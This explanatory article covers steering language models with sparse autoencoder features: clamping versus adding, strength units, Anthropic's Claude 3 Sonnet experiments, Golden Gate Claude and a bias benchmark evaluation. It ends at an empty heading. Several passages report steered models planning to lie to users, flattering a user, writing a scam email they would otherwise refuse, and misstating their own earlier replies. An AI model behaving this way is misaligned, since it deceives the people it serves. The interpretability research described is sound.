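# Predicted and observed effects of steering language models with sparse autoencoder features

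## How a model is steered with one of its features

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its prompt or trained weights. Researchers first use a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the model's internal activity into thousands or millions of components, known as features. Each feature tends to become active on a recognisable kind of text, and a person or another model gives it a short label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". The researchers then raise or lower one feature's activity and read what the model writes.

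A feature's label suggests what steering with it should do. Increasing the activation of a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" should make the model talk about the bridge, and it did in Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that the AI company Anthropic ran for a day in May 2024. With other features, the labelled behaviour fails to appear, other changes accompany it, or the text becomes incoherent. Comparing these results requires knowing how the experimenters changed the model and by how much.

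### The residual stream and the autoencoder

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Because layers pass information to one another by adding to this sum, an experimenter can add a vector too, and later layers will read it. The added vector stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it.

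According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and making the directions almost perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, activity along one looks like slight activity along others. The model can tolerate this interference because few concepts are present in any one piece of text.

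Researchers use SAEs to unpick this packing. They record residual-stream vectors from a large body of text and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The encoder half computes how strongly each feature i is active on a vector x:

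fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a set of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative number into zero, so that most features come out at exactly zero. The decoder half rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes to the residual stream when it is active, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, where the double bars stand for the length of a vector:

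L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the trade-off between them. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors. The factor also lets Templeton and colleagues treat every decoder direction as having length one and count fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖ as the activation, so a feature with activation 5 contributes a vector 5 units long.

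On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token in each of their dictionaries, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is reconstruction error, and leaving it out would damage the model even before any steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. These SAEs replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which zeroes any activation below a learned threshold, and their loss penalises the number of active features instead of the total activity.

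### Where a label comes from

Training does not label the features, so someone has to look at the texts that activate each one and describe what they have in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer model, did this both by hand and by machine. In the manual analysis, one team member scored features and individual neurons without knowing which was which. He sampled texts from the whole range of activation, because a feature or neuron can look coherent in its strongest examples and less so at lower activations. The work was slow, and he scored 412 slices of activation across 162 features and neurons.

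In the automated version, Claude read examples of tokens on which a feature fired, wrote an explanation, and used the explanation alone to predict the feature's activation on text it had not seen. Claude made 540 predictions per feature, and the score was their correlation with the true activations. This is an input score, since it measures how well the explanation matches the text that activates the feature.

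Everyday practice is simpler. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe two standard aids for interpreting a feature: the snippets that activate it most, and the output tokens that its direction raises most when the experimenter multiplies it directly through the model's final step, skipping the layers between. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes the standard protocol as labelling a feature from its top-activating texts, then steering with it once at one typical strength. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the topic tags that Stack Exchange users had put on their own posts, so the label's wording came from people who had never seen the feature.

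### Clamping and adding

The method in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is clamping, which fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value c. At each token, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Encode the residual vector x, which gives an activation for every feature. Call the chosen feature's own activation a.
2. Decode these activations to get the reconstruction x̂, and keep the error, x − x̂.
3. Replace a with c and leave every other activation alone.
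4. Decode the edited list, add the error back, and hand the result to the next layer.

Templeton and colleagues do this at every token of every input. They also allow c to be negative, which subtracts the feature's direction, although the encoder never produces a negative activation.

The procedure sounds elaborate, but most of it cancels. The decoder is a weighted sum, so changing one weight from a to c changes the sum by (c − a)d, where d is the feature's decoder direction. Adding back the error then gives:

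x′ = x̂ + (c − a)d + (x − x̂) = x + (c − a)d

Clamping therefore only adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream. The other features and the SAE's reconstruction error drop out of the calculation, and the encoder is needed only to compute a.

Additive steering skips the encoder and adds a fixed amount s at each chosen position:

x′ = x + s d

When a feature is inactive, a is zero, so the two methods are identical if s equals c. They differ when the feature is already active. If the experimenter chooses the value 2 and the feature's activation is already 4, additive steering raises it to 6, while clamping lowers it to 2, even though the experimenter meant to turn the feature up. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses additive steering to avoid these sign flips. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ways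 to control Gemma models, includes another remedy called "minimum clamping", which intervenes only where the activation is below the target.

Researchers have not settled which method steers better. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an Eiffel Tower feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. He found that clamping brought the tower into more answers without harming fluency, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues had found for Gemma.

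"Clamping" also refers to a slightly different operation. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives a version for steering vectors in general, which replaces the residual vector's whole component along the steering direction with a fixed amount. The SAE version removes only the amount given by the encoder's activation for the feature. Because of interference, a residual vector can have a small positive component along a feature's direction when the encoder outputs zero, and the two versions then add different amounts.

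### Units of strength

A steering strength can be interpreted only if its unit is known. Templeton and colleagues measure it in multiples of the feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data. The strength needed varied by feature. They clamped a transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum and the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, at which point the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They typically tried values between −10 and 10, and at around 100 in either direction the model tended to repeat one token indefinitely.

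Interesting results usually required setting the feature to values outside the range it reaches without intervention. The suspected reason is that a feature normally activates together with several related ones, so a single feature has to be set to an extreme value to make up for the absence of the others.

Even this unit is ambiguous, because "one maximum" can be a level to set or an amount to add. If a feature is already at its maximum, clamping it to one maximum changes nothing, while adding one maximum doubles its activation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) states that it adds its 1, 2 and 5 maxima. *CorrSteer* (2025) instead adds the feature's mean activation over the samples on which the model did the task successfully.

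The other common way to measure steering strength is relative to the length of the residual stream vector. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the average length at the layer they steered was about 1577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a steering vector of length 10 would therefore amount to about 29% of the average length in Llama but only 0.6% in Qwen, so they scaled their range of strengths to each model.

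Louapre's best strength was about half the typical length of the residual vector at his layer. His feature's maximum activation was 4.77, so following Anthropic in steering at 5 to 10 times the maximum would have meant strengths of roughly 25 to 50, and he got gibberish almost every time he went above 20. He could not explain why Claude tolerated so much more. The same multiple of the maximum activation can be a small or large change to the residual vector, depending on how large the maximum is relative to that vector's length.

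| Study | Intervention | Unit of strength | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | clamp, every token | maximum activation | usually −10 to 10 |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | clamp, every token | raw activation | 100 to 575, chosen per feature and label |
| *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* | add | maximum activation | 1, 2 and 5 |
| *CorrSteer* | add, while the model generates | mean activation on successful samples | one value per feature |
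| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | add, every token | length of the push | up to 1000 (Qwen), 400 (Gemma), 10 (Llama), in either direction |
| *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* | add, final token only | multiple of the decoder direction | 1 |

### A worked example

Suppose a residual vector has length 100 and a feature is inactive on the current token. The feature's maximum activation is 5, and its decoder direction has length one and is perpendicular to the residual vector. Clamping the feature to 10 times its maximum raises its activation from 0 to 50, which adds a vector of length 50 to the residual vector.

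By Pythagoras the new length is √(100² + 50²), or about 112. The cosine between the old vector and the new one, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, is 100/112, or about 0.89. The vector has turned by some 27 degrees. The same sum for other strengths gives:

| Target, in maxima | Length added | New length | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100.1 | 0.999 |
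| 5 | 25 | 103 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 50 | 112 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 500 | 510 | 0.20 |

Steering at a feature's maximum activation barely changes the residual vector, which makes it less surprising that experimenters go beyond the feature's natural range. Models typically rescale the residual vector before each layer processes it, so the change in direction probably matters more than the added length. After rescaling, steering at 10 times the maximum leaves the original content at 89% of its former size, alongside a new component half as large as that remaining content. At 100 times the maximum, very little of the original content is left.

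The choice between clamping and adding matters more when the target is close to the feature's existing activation. If the feature in the example had been active at 3, clamping would have added 47 units and additive steering 50. With a target equal to the feature's maximum activation, clamping would have added 2 units and additive steering 5.

Real activation vectors vary in length from token to token, so a prediction based on their average length can be wrong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added a steering vector of length 1000 to Qwen's activation vectors, which had an average length of 1577. This should have made the vectors about 1.18 times as long, but they became 1.57 times as long. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the difference to shorter vectors at the positions where the model writes its answer, which average about 840. Using 840 in the formula gives roughly 1.55.

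Neither the length nor the cosine depends on what the feature represents. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the residual vector, so a random push of 50 units would produce the same length and cosine. Careful studies therefore include a random-direction control, a push of equal size along a random vector, to separate the effects of a particular feature from the effects of any push that large.

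### What a label may be taken to predict

The simplest expectation is an on-target effect, meaning that the model shows the behaviour the feature is named for. For example, increasing the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature should make the model write about the bridge.

People often also assume that steering will change little else. The model should still answer the question, write coherent sentences, and keep its arithmetic and opinions as they were. Any change that steering causes besides the named behaviour is an off-target effect. Steering with a feature can fully produce the named behaviour and still cause severe off-target effects, for instance by putting the bridge into every answer while ruining the answers.

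A full prediction would also include the steering strength needed. A feature's label doesn't include this number, so most studies find it by trial and error. In *AxBench* a judge model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues try several strengths, pick the best on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half. This is a fair test of how well a feature can steer, but it finds the strength by search rather than predicting it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) objects that existing work largely selects and tunes features retrospectively. It treats the on-target score as a function of the steering coefficient and aims to predict, before steering, how large a coefficient a feature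 will need to reach a set threshold.

Louapre's feature had the effect its label predicted on two prompts, but at different strengths. When asked "Who are you?", Llama described itself as a large metal structure with a push of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish with a push of 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11.

It is harder to test the effects of steering in contexts where the feature is normally inactive than to explain the feature's activations. Someone labeling a feature can see the texts that activate it and look for a description that fits them. Checking the description on new text, as the automated pipeline does, helps catch a bad fit, but it tests only whether the description predicts when the feature activates.

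A feature's neat firing pattern can also come from the text alone. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, destroying what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the features still fired cleanly on single words such as "file" or "nature". Templeton and colleagues write that a feature "could consistently respond to something, and then have no function".

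An SAE is trained on the model's activations without regard to what later layers do with them, so a feature's effects on the output are independent evidence about its label. Bricken and colleagues switched off an Arabic-script feature within Arabic text and found that the model's predictions got worse. They then pinned the same feature at its highest observed value on a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, and the model's continuation fitted the label. The second test is stricter because nothing in a list of numbers makes Arabic likely, and a label based on Arabic text has to hold outside that text. The steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet have the same form.

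Successful steering under those conditions is good evidence that the label captures something the model uses. A failure is harder to interpret because the label may be wrong, the feature may have no function, the steering may have been too weak or too strong, or the feature may work only together with others that are inactive on that prompt. The later layers also receive a combination of activations that ordinary text may never produce, so some odd behaviour could come from this unusual input and have little to do with the feature's usual role.

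## The view that a feature's label predicts what steering will do

The most optimistic view of steering is that a good label, written from the texts that activate a feature, also predicts what the model will do when someone turns the feature up. Anthropic's interpretability team built the case for this view in 2023 and 2024. If a model represents each concept as a direction, then later layers respond to the concept by reading that direction, so activating it artificially should affect them much as natural activation does. For example, turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature should make the model continue as though the bridge had come up.

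For Bricken and colleagues, success required consistent interpretations of when a feature is active and of what changing it does to the rest of the network. Among other benefits, they hoped to be able to change a network's behaviour "in predictable ways" by changing its features.

### Tests on a one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 features trained on the neurons' outputs. With only one layer, a feature acts on the output almost directly, so the researchers could calculate how much each feature raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. For the Arabic-script feature, the effect on most tokens was close to zero. It was much higher for a small, separate group of tokens, which were Arabic characters and the fragments the model uses to spell them.

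The pinning and switching-off experiments with this feature agreed with the calculation, and switching it off did more damage where it had been more active. The feature also had the small side effect of making punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts less likely.

The Arabic feature was one of a handful that Bricken and colleagues describe as cherry-picked because they were easy to analyse. A broader test covered the whole dictionary. Claude was given only the explanation it had already written for a feature and guessed whether the feature makes a given token more likely. Half the tokens were ones the feature strongly promotes and half were random, so chance was 50%. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for individual neurons. Of all the early evidence, this test comes closest to measuring how well a label predicts an effect, because the features were not hand-picked. Still,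 about a quarter of the guesses were wrong, even though the network had no later layers that could alter a feature's effect.

Some of the mismatches arise because a label describes the input a feature fires on, and predicting the effect of steering also requires knowing what usually comes next. One feature in the dictionary fires mainly on digits within base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. It favours digits much less than a sister feature that fires on letters does, although someone who labelled it "digits in base64" might expect steering to produce more digits. The likely reason is that the model's tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a token holding a single digit is never followed by another digit. Similarly, a feature that fires on "the" in mathematical prose promotes nouns such as "denominator". Bricken and colleagues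 write that every feature in a one-layer model can be interpreted by its action as well as by its input.

### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues moved the test to a commercial model, Anthropic's fine-tuned Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose its middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. Half of the model's layers came after that point, so nobody could directly calculate which tokens a feature promoted.

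*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives separate evidence for two claims about each feature. The first is specificity, meaning that the concept in the feature's label is reliably present in the text when the feature is active. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 activations of each of four features for specificity, from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The texts with strong activations all matched their labels well. The second claim is that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. The labels were based only on contexts where the features were active, but the steering was done in contexts where they were inactive. The steering prompts were also in a question-and-answer chat format, which the SAEs' training text did not include.

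The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the simplest case. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it was an AI model and had none. With the feature clamped to 10 times its maximum activation, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its form as the bridge itself, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The transit infrastructure feature is broader. It fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, so one would expect the steered model to mention some way of getting across or through something. With this feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

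The code error feature gives the best-documented case, because Templeton and colleagues first worked to pin down its label. It fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English walking directions. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, and then steered with it in both directions:

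- With the feature at 3 times its maximum, they gave the model a correct Python function and a request to add 1 and 2. One would expect the model to behave as if something had gone wrong. It invented an error message, which stated that Python cannot add two integers.
- With the feature at minus 5 times its maximum, they gave it the misspelled version. One would expect the model to overlook the mistake. It predicted the output 3, which is what the code would have printed without the misspelling.
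- When they added Python's marker for a new line of input to the end of that second prompt, the model went further and rewrote the function with the spelling corrected.

A related feature fires on functions that perform addition, including functions that do so only by calling another one. Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 5 times its maximum and asked the model for the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 2 without steering, but with steering it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Code is a demanding test because it has a correct answer to compare against. The steered model gave the answer that addition would give, whereas a merely confused model could have given any wrong answer.

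Other features concern how the model behaves. The secrecy feature fires on talk of covert operations and discretion, so one would expect steering with it to make the model more secretive. At 5 times the feature's maximum activation, and with a scratchpad to think in, Claude wrote out a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. Another feature fires on dialogue involving assistants and seems to be especially active in chats with Claude, so turning it down should make the model less like an assistant. At minus 2 times its maximum, the model still offered help but no longer introduced itself as an AI created by Anthropic, answering "Who are you?" with "I am a person who is here to help you".

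The remaining cases with a stated strength follow the same pattern:

| Feature | Strength, in maxima | What the label suggests | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | insecure code | a C program that reserves one byte too few for a string and never frees the memory |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | flattery | extravagant praise for a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses"; the unsteered model corrected the claim |
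| Scam emails | 10 | text like a scam email | an urgent plea for $1,000,000, after the unsteered model had refused to write an email asking for money |
| Gender bias awareness | 5 | discussion of gender gaps between professions | only "she" and "her" for a nurse, with a comment on stereotypes; the unsteered model had used both "he" and "she" |

Templeton and colleagues called this "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses its features. This is a good argument because the way they chose the label "scam emails" did not guarantee that steering with the feature would make the model write a scam email it would otherwise refuse to write.

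### Results the labels did not foretell

Several of the same experiments also produced behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the label. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" suggests that the model will talk about the bridge, but not that it will identify itself as the bridge. The label for code errors gave no reason to expect that the invented error message would contain a real person's name, which Templeton and colleagues removed before publication.

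Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation. The label predicts hateful text, and the model did write racist abuse. But it alternated the abuse with attacks on itself for having written it, calling itself a "deplorable bot" that should be eliminated from the internet. The researchers found this unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested a kind of internal conflict. They describe the experiment as something like forcing the model to do what its training had taught it to resist. On that account, the behaviour depends on both the feature and the habits the model acquired in fine-tuning, and texts that activate the feature are evidence only about the feature.

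The effect of steering with the internal conflict feature differs from what its label suggests in a more useful way. When a user asks Claude to forget a word, the model tends to claim that it has, although it cannot remove a word from a conversation. Templeton and colleagues found that the internal conflict feature, which fires on dilemmas and divided loyalties, was active just before this false claim. When they clamped it to twice its maximum before the final reply, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Someone who had only the label would more likely have expected hesitation than honesty. Steering with a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer, as its label would suggest.

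Templeton and colleagues count the internal conflict result in favour of their method because they would not have thought to look for such a feature beforehand. This is a fair point about discovery, but the result is weaker evidence that a feature's label predicts what steering will do, because they found the feature by examining the model's activations at the moment of the false claim.

Predicting the effect of steering from a label is difficult partly because a label can support two different expectations. Steering may make the model respond as if the concept were present in the text, as when it reported an error in correct code. Or it may make the model produce the concept itself, as when it wrote insecure code or a scam email. With the gender bias feature, the model did some of both, giving a stereotyped answer and then commenting on the stereotype. In nearly every case, a reader could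 have predicted the subject of the steered answer from the label, but the label was much less useful for predicting what the model would do with that subject.

### Directions built from a few examples

Comparing SAE features with directions found by a simpler method can show whether the SAE adds anything. The simpler method is to collect a few texts that contain a concept and a few that do not, then subtract the model's average activations on the second group from those on the first. The resulting direction also has a label, because whoever built it knows which concept the texts contain.

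Templeton and colleagues tried this on seven concepts for which feature steering had already worked. For each concept, they measured last-token activations on the one or two positive and negative examples that had helped them find the feature, writing negative examples where none existed. They then adjusted the strength by hand in steps as small as 0.1, raising it when nothing changed and lowering it when the output became nonsense.

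Two of the seven directions, those for gender bias and agreement, steered about as well as the corresponding features. The other five, for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, did not steer the model usefully. Templeton and colleagues also could not interpret any of the example-based directions by looking at the texts that activate them most.

The result gives the optimistic view some support. Deriving a direction from relevant text does not guarantee that it will steer as its name suggests, and the SAE features did better in this respect. But the comparison used seven concepts where features had succeeded, so it could not show them failing. One or two examples is also very little to build a direction from, and Templeton and colleagues say that other methods may do as well or better with more data.

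### Golden Gate Claude

Two days after the study came out, Anthropic let the public try the model steered with the bridge feature on its website, and warned that it might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways. When asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that could not wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic called the steering "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, and contrasted it with a hidden instruction to pretend to be a bridge and with fine-tuning, which trains a model on extra data.

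That describes the intervention reasonably well, since it adds a multiple of one direction, but it describes the answers poorly, because the model brought up the bridge in response to unrelated requests. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican. The model first suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's striking orange colour and its "beautiful suspension cables". In a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, it told him to pour the chocolate over the bridge and let it dry, and added that pedestrians would still be able to walk across.

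In a longer conversation, which riceissa published as *golden gate claude, round 1* (2024), the model gave its name as Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, and wrote that it had no physical form. Unlike in the published example, then, the bridge had not replaced its identity. The model next wrote that it was not obsessed with the bridge and had not kept mentioning it, although it had mentioned the bridge in every reply up to that point. riceissa proposed a game in which the model had to avoid mentioning San Francisco and the bridge for ten replies. The model accepted and lost, then apologised and lost again. In one round it wrote that it was not located anywhere near San Francisco, and when challenged, it wrote that it had not mentioned the city. It eventually gave up and wrote that it would never tire of admiring the bridge.

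The label accounts for the mentions of the bridge but not for the model's false statements about its own replies. One possible explanation is that the unsteered Claude would correctly deny having an obsession, and that steering changed what the model wrote about without changing its standard description of itself.

These are anecdotes, and people tend to share the funniest ones. Still, unlike the published cases, the demonstration tested steering on prompts the researchers did not choose. The labelled concept appeared even on subjects as unrelated to it as pelicans and pretzels.

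### How much the examples can support

Templeton and colleagues chose the four features in their specificity tests because the features were straightforward to interpret, and they state that these are not representative of the SAEs' features in general. Each steering result consists of one or two example answers beside the unsteered one, which shows that the behaviour can happen but not how often it does. They do not report how many features failed to steer as labelled.

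The experimenters also had some freedom to choose each steering strength after seeing its effects, and the published strengths run from 2 to 20 times the maximum. The study records no predictions made before steering, so the researchers judged whether label and behaviour matched after they had seen both. This matters little for "addition", where the expected answer is a number, but more for labels such as "secrecy" or "internal conflicts", which a wide range of replies could be said to fit.

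The code-rewriting example is the most striking result but also among the most fragile. Templeton and colleagues call it "somewhat delicate" because it is sensitive to the details of the prompt. They argue that its occurring at all suggests a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs. This is a fair argument about what the feature represents, but the sensitivity is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict the effect of steering, because an extra marker at the end of the prompt can change the result while the label stays the same.

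They also report no random-direction control for these cases, and some cases need one more than others. A random push is very unlikely to make a model claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge or read a multiplication as a sum. But a large push might disturb a model's usual answers enough that it stops introducing itself as Anthropic's AI or stops pretending to have forgotten a word. Either the concept named in the feature's label or general disruption could explain those two results.

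Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that a feature's downstream effects might differ from what its activation patterns suggest, which is the failure that would hurt their view most. They wrote in May 2024 that they had seen no evidence of this, but hand-picked successes were unlikely to reveal much. Anthropic later followed these examples with a quantitative study of 29 features.

### What the bridge feature usually fires on

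*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post that appeared soon after the demonstration ended, objects to the names themselves, arguing that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. From the graph of Claude 3 Opus's ratings, the critic estimated that the bridge label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. The median text that activates the feature is rated "irrelevant". The critic compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which picks out a real but extreme association.

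Templeton and colleagues themselves reported that the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023. When their Arabic feature was barely active, 25% of the tokens were Arabic, and when its activation was above 5, 98% were. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: the model may represent low confidence or a loosely related idea with weak activation, the SAE may separate features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low activations.

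They answer the objection by saying that weak activations probably do not mean much and that strong ones influence behaviour most. They note that rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. A reader who replied to the blog post proposed weighting activations by size instead of counting them. In an invented example, 10 of a feature's 100 activations are about the bridge and average 30 units, while the other 90 are about something else and average 2. The bridge accounts for 10% of the activations but 300 of the 480 units, or about 63% of the total, so both sides can be right about the same feature.

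The objection matters little for steering upwards, because clamping to 10 times the maximum pushes the feature far beyond the weak range where the label fails, and the critic agrees that the feature does correspond to the bridge at very high activation. It matters more for other uses. The critic argues that an alarm that went off whenever the code error feature was active would go off for many things besides errors. Turning a feature down is also riskier than turning it up, because it removes the weak activations along with the strong ones, and the model may be using the weak ones for something the label doesn't describe. In the experiment with the misspelled function, the model still predicted a sensible output with the code error feature at minus 5 times its maximum. This gives some reassurance, but the experiment covers only one prompt.

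The claim that large activations matter most is better supported in small models than in large ones. In a one-layer network, a feature's effect on the output grows almost in proportion to its activation. For deeper models, Bricken and colleagues write that the claim rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments and lacks a "watertight argument". In a related test on two prompts, Templeton and colleagues switched off each active feature in turn and recorded how much the answer changed. The correlation between a feature's activation and the size of this effect was only 0.12. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Removing the California feature had one of the largest effects on the answer, Sacramento, although 96 other features were more active across the prompt.

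This comparison means that how strongly a feature activates on a text poorly predicts how much it contributes to what the model writes next. It does not refute the claim that any one feature has more influence when it is more active, because it compares different features.

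## The view that a label says when a feature fires, not what it does

SAE training ignores the model's later layers, and labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature. On this view, a label is only a hypothesis about which inputs activate the feature, and experimenters have to test the feature's effect on the output separately.

A feature that tracks a subject doesn't necessarily make the model talk about it. The model might use the feature to avoid the subject, for example, or to get the grammar of the next word right. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, require that a feature be active on its concept and that altering the feature change the concept's role in the output. A label written from the texts that activate a feature is evidence only for the first requirement.

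Anthropic changed to much the same view within five months of Golden Gate Claude. Its *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports the measurements behind the change and concludes that there is "no inherent reason" why the contexts that activate a feature should correspond to its effect on the output.

### How Anthropic tested 29 features

The 29 features came from the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) lists them all. Most concern social bias or politics, with labels such as "Gender bias awareness", "Pro-life, anti-abortion" and "Political neutrality, non-partisanship". A few concern other things, including one for Asian food and one for refusal.

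Anthropic varied the strength between −20 and 20, a range it calls arbitrary. It refers readers to *Scaling Monosemanticity* for the details of the method, where the unit is the feature's maximum activation. At each strength, the steered model answered several sets of multiple-choice questions:

- BBQ, a test of nine kinds of social bias
- questions about abortion and immigration, from a set written by language models, which have no correct answer and show which side the model picks
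- MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research; both measure whether the model can still do its job

The main advance over the published examples is that every feature went through every test, including those where its label predicts no change. For example, a feature for gender bias was also tested on questions about age, religion and abortion.

Anthropic drew 10 samples per question to estimate how often the model chose each answer. If the model picks an answer half the time, the standard error on that question is about 16 percentage points. Averaging over many questions reduces this error, but Anthropic still attributes some fluctuation in its plots to sampling noise, especially near a steering strength of zero. Small changes in its results therefore deserve little weight.

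### What a higher bias score means

Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote the *BBQ* test by hand, basing it on stereotypes that sources had documented as harmful. In one item, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The possible answers are the girl, the boy and some version of "unknown". "Unknown" is correct unless the item includes extra sentences that settle the answer, as it does in another version. Each item also comes with a reverse question, in this case who is good at maths, so that a model with a general preference for answering "the girl" does not look biased for that reason alone.

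An answer counts as biased if it fits the stereotype, such as "the girl" for who is bad at maths or "the boy" for who is good at it. The basic score is:

s = 2 × (biased answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1

It runs from −100%, when every such answer goes against the stereotype, to 100%, when every one fits it. For the items with too little information, Parrish and colleagues multiply s by the model's error rate, because biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent.

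Suppose a model answers 100 of these items, with 80 "unknown" answers and 15 stereotyped answers among the other 20. Then s is 50%, the error rate is 20%, and the final score is 10%. If the model answers "unknown" 60 times and gives 30 stereotyped answers among the other 40, s is still 50% but the final score doubles to 20%. The same share of its guesses is stereotyped as before, but it guesses more often. A feature can therefore raise the score either by making a larger share of the model's guesses stereotyped or by making it answer "unknown" less often.

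A score near zero is also weak evidence. Parrish and colleagues warn that it shows only that answers do not lean consistently one way across a small set of templates written for the United States.

### Where the labels held

The political features gave the clearest successes. As the steering strength rose from −5 to 5, the anti-abortion feature increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points, and the feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47. The left-wing feature also cut anti-immigration answers from 25% to almost none. A feature for awareness of discrimination reduced anti-immigration answers by 25 points. Anthropic suggests this may be because the model recognised that some answers would be discriminatory.

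The feature for political neutrality raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic reads 50% as neutral, which is what one would expect from the label. But a confused model that picked sides at random would also score 50%, so this result does not by itself show that the model became balanced.

Turning up the "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple Perspectives" feature tended to lower the bias score in all nine BBQ categories. Compared with no steering, setting "Multiple Perspectives" to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%. "Neutrality and Impartiality" slightly reduced the model's accuracy on BBQ, but "Multiple Perspectives" did not.

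Neutrality might reduce accuracy because of the scoring rule. A model that answers "unknown" more often gets a lower bias score on the items with too little information, but it gets more of the other items wrong. Anthropic does not test this explanation, but it would fit the label quite well, since declining to choose is one way of being impartial.

### Where they did not

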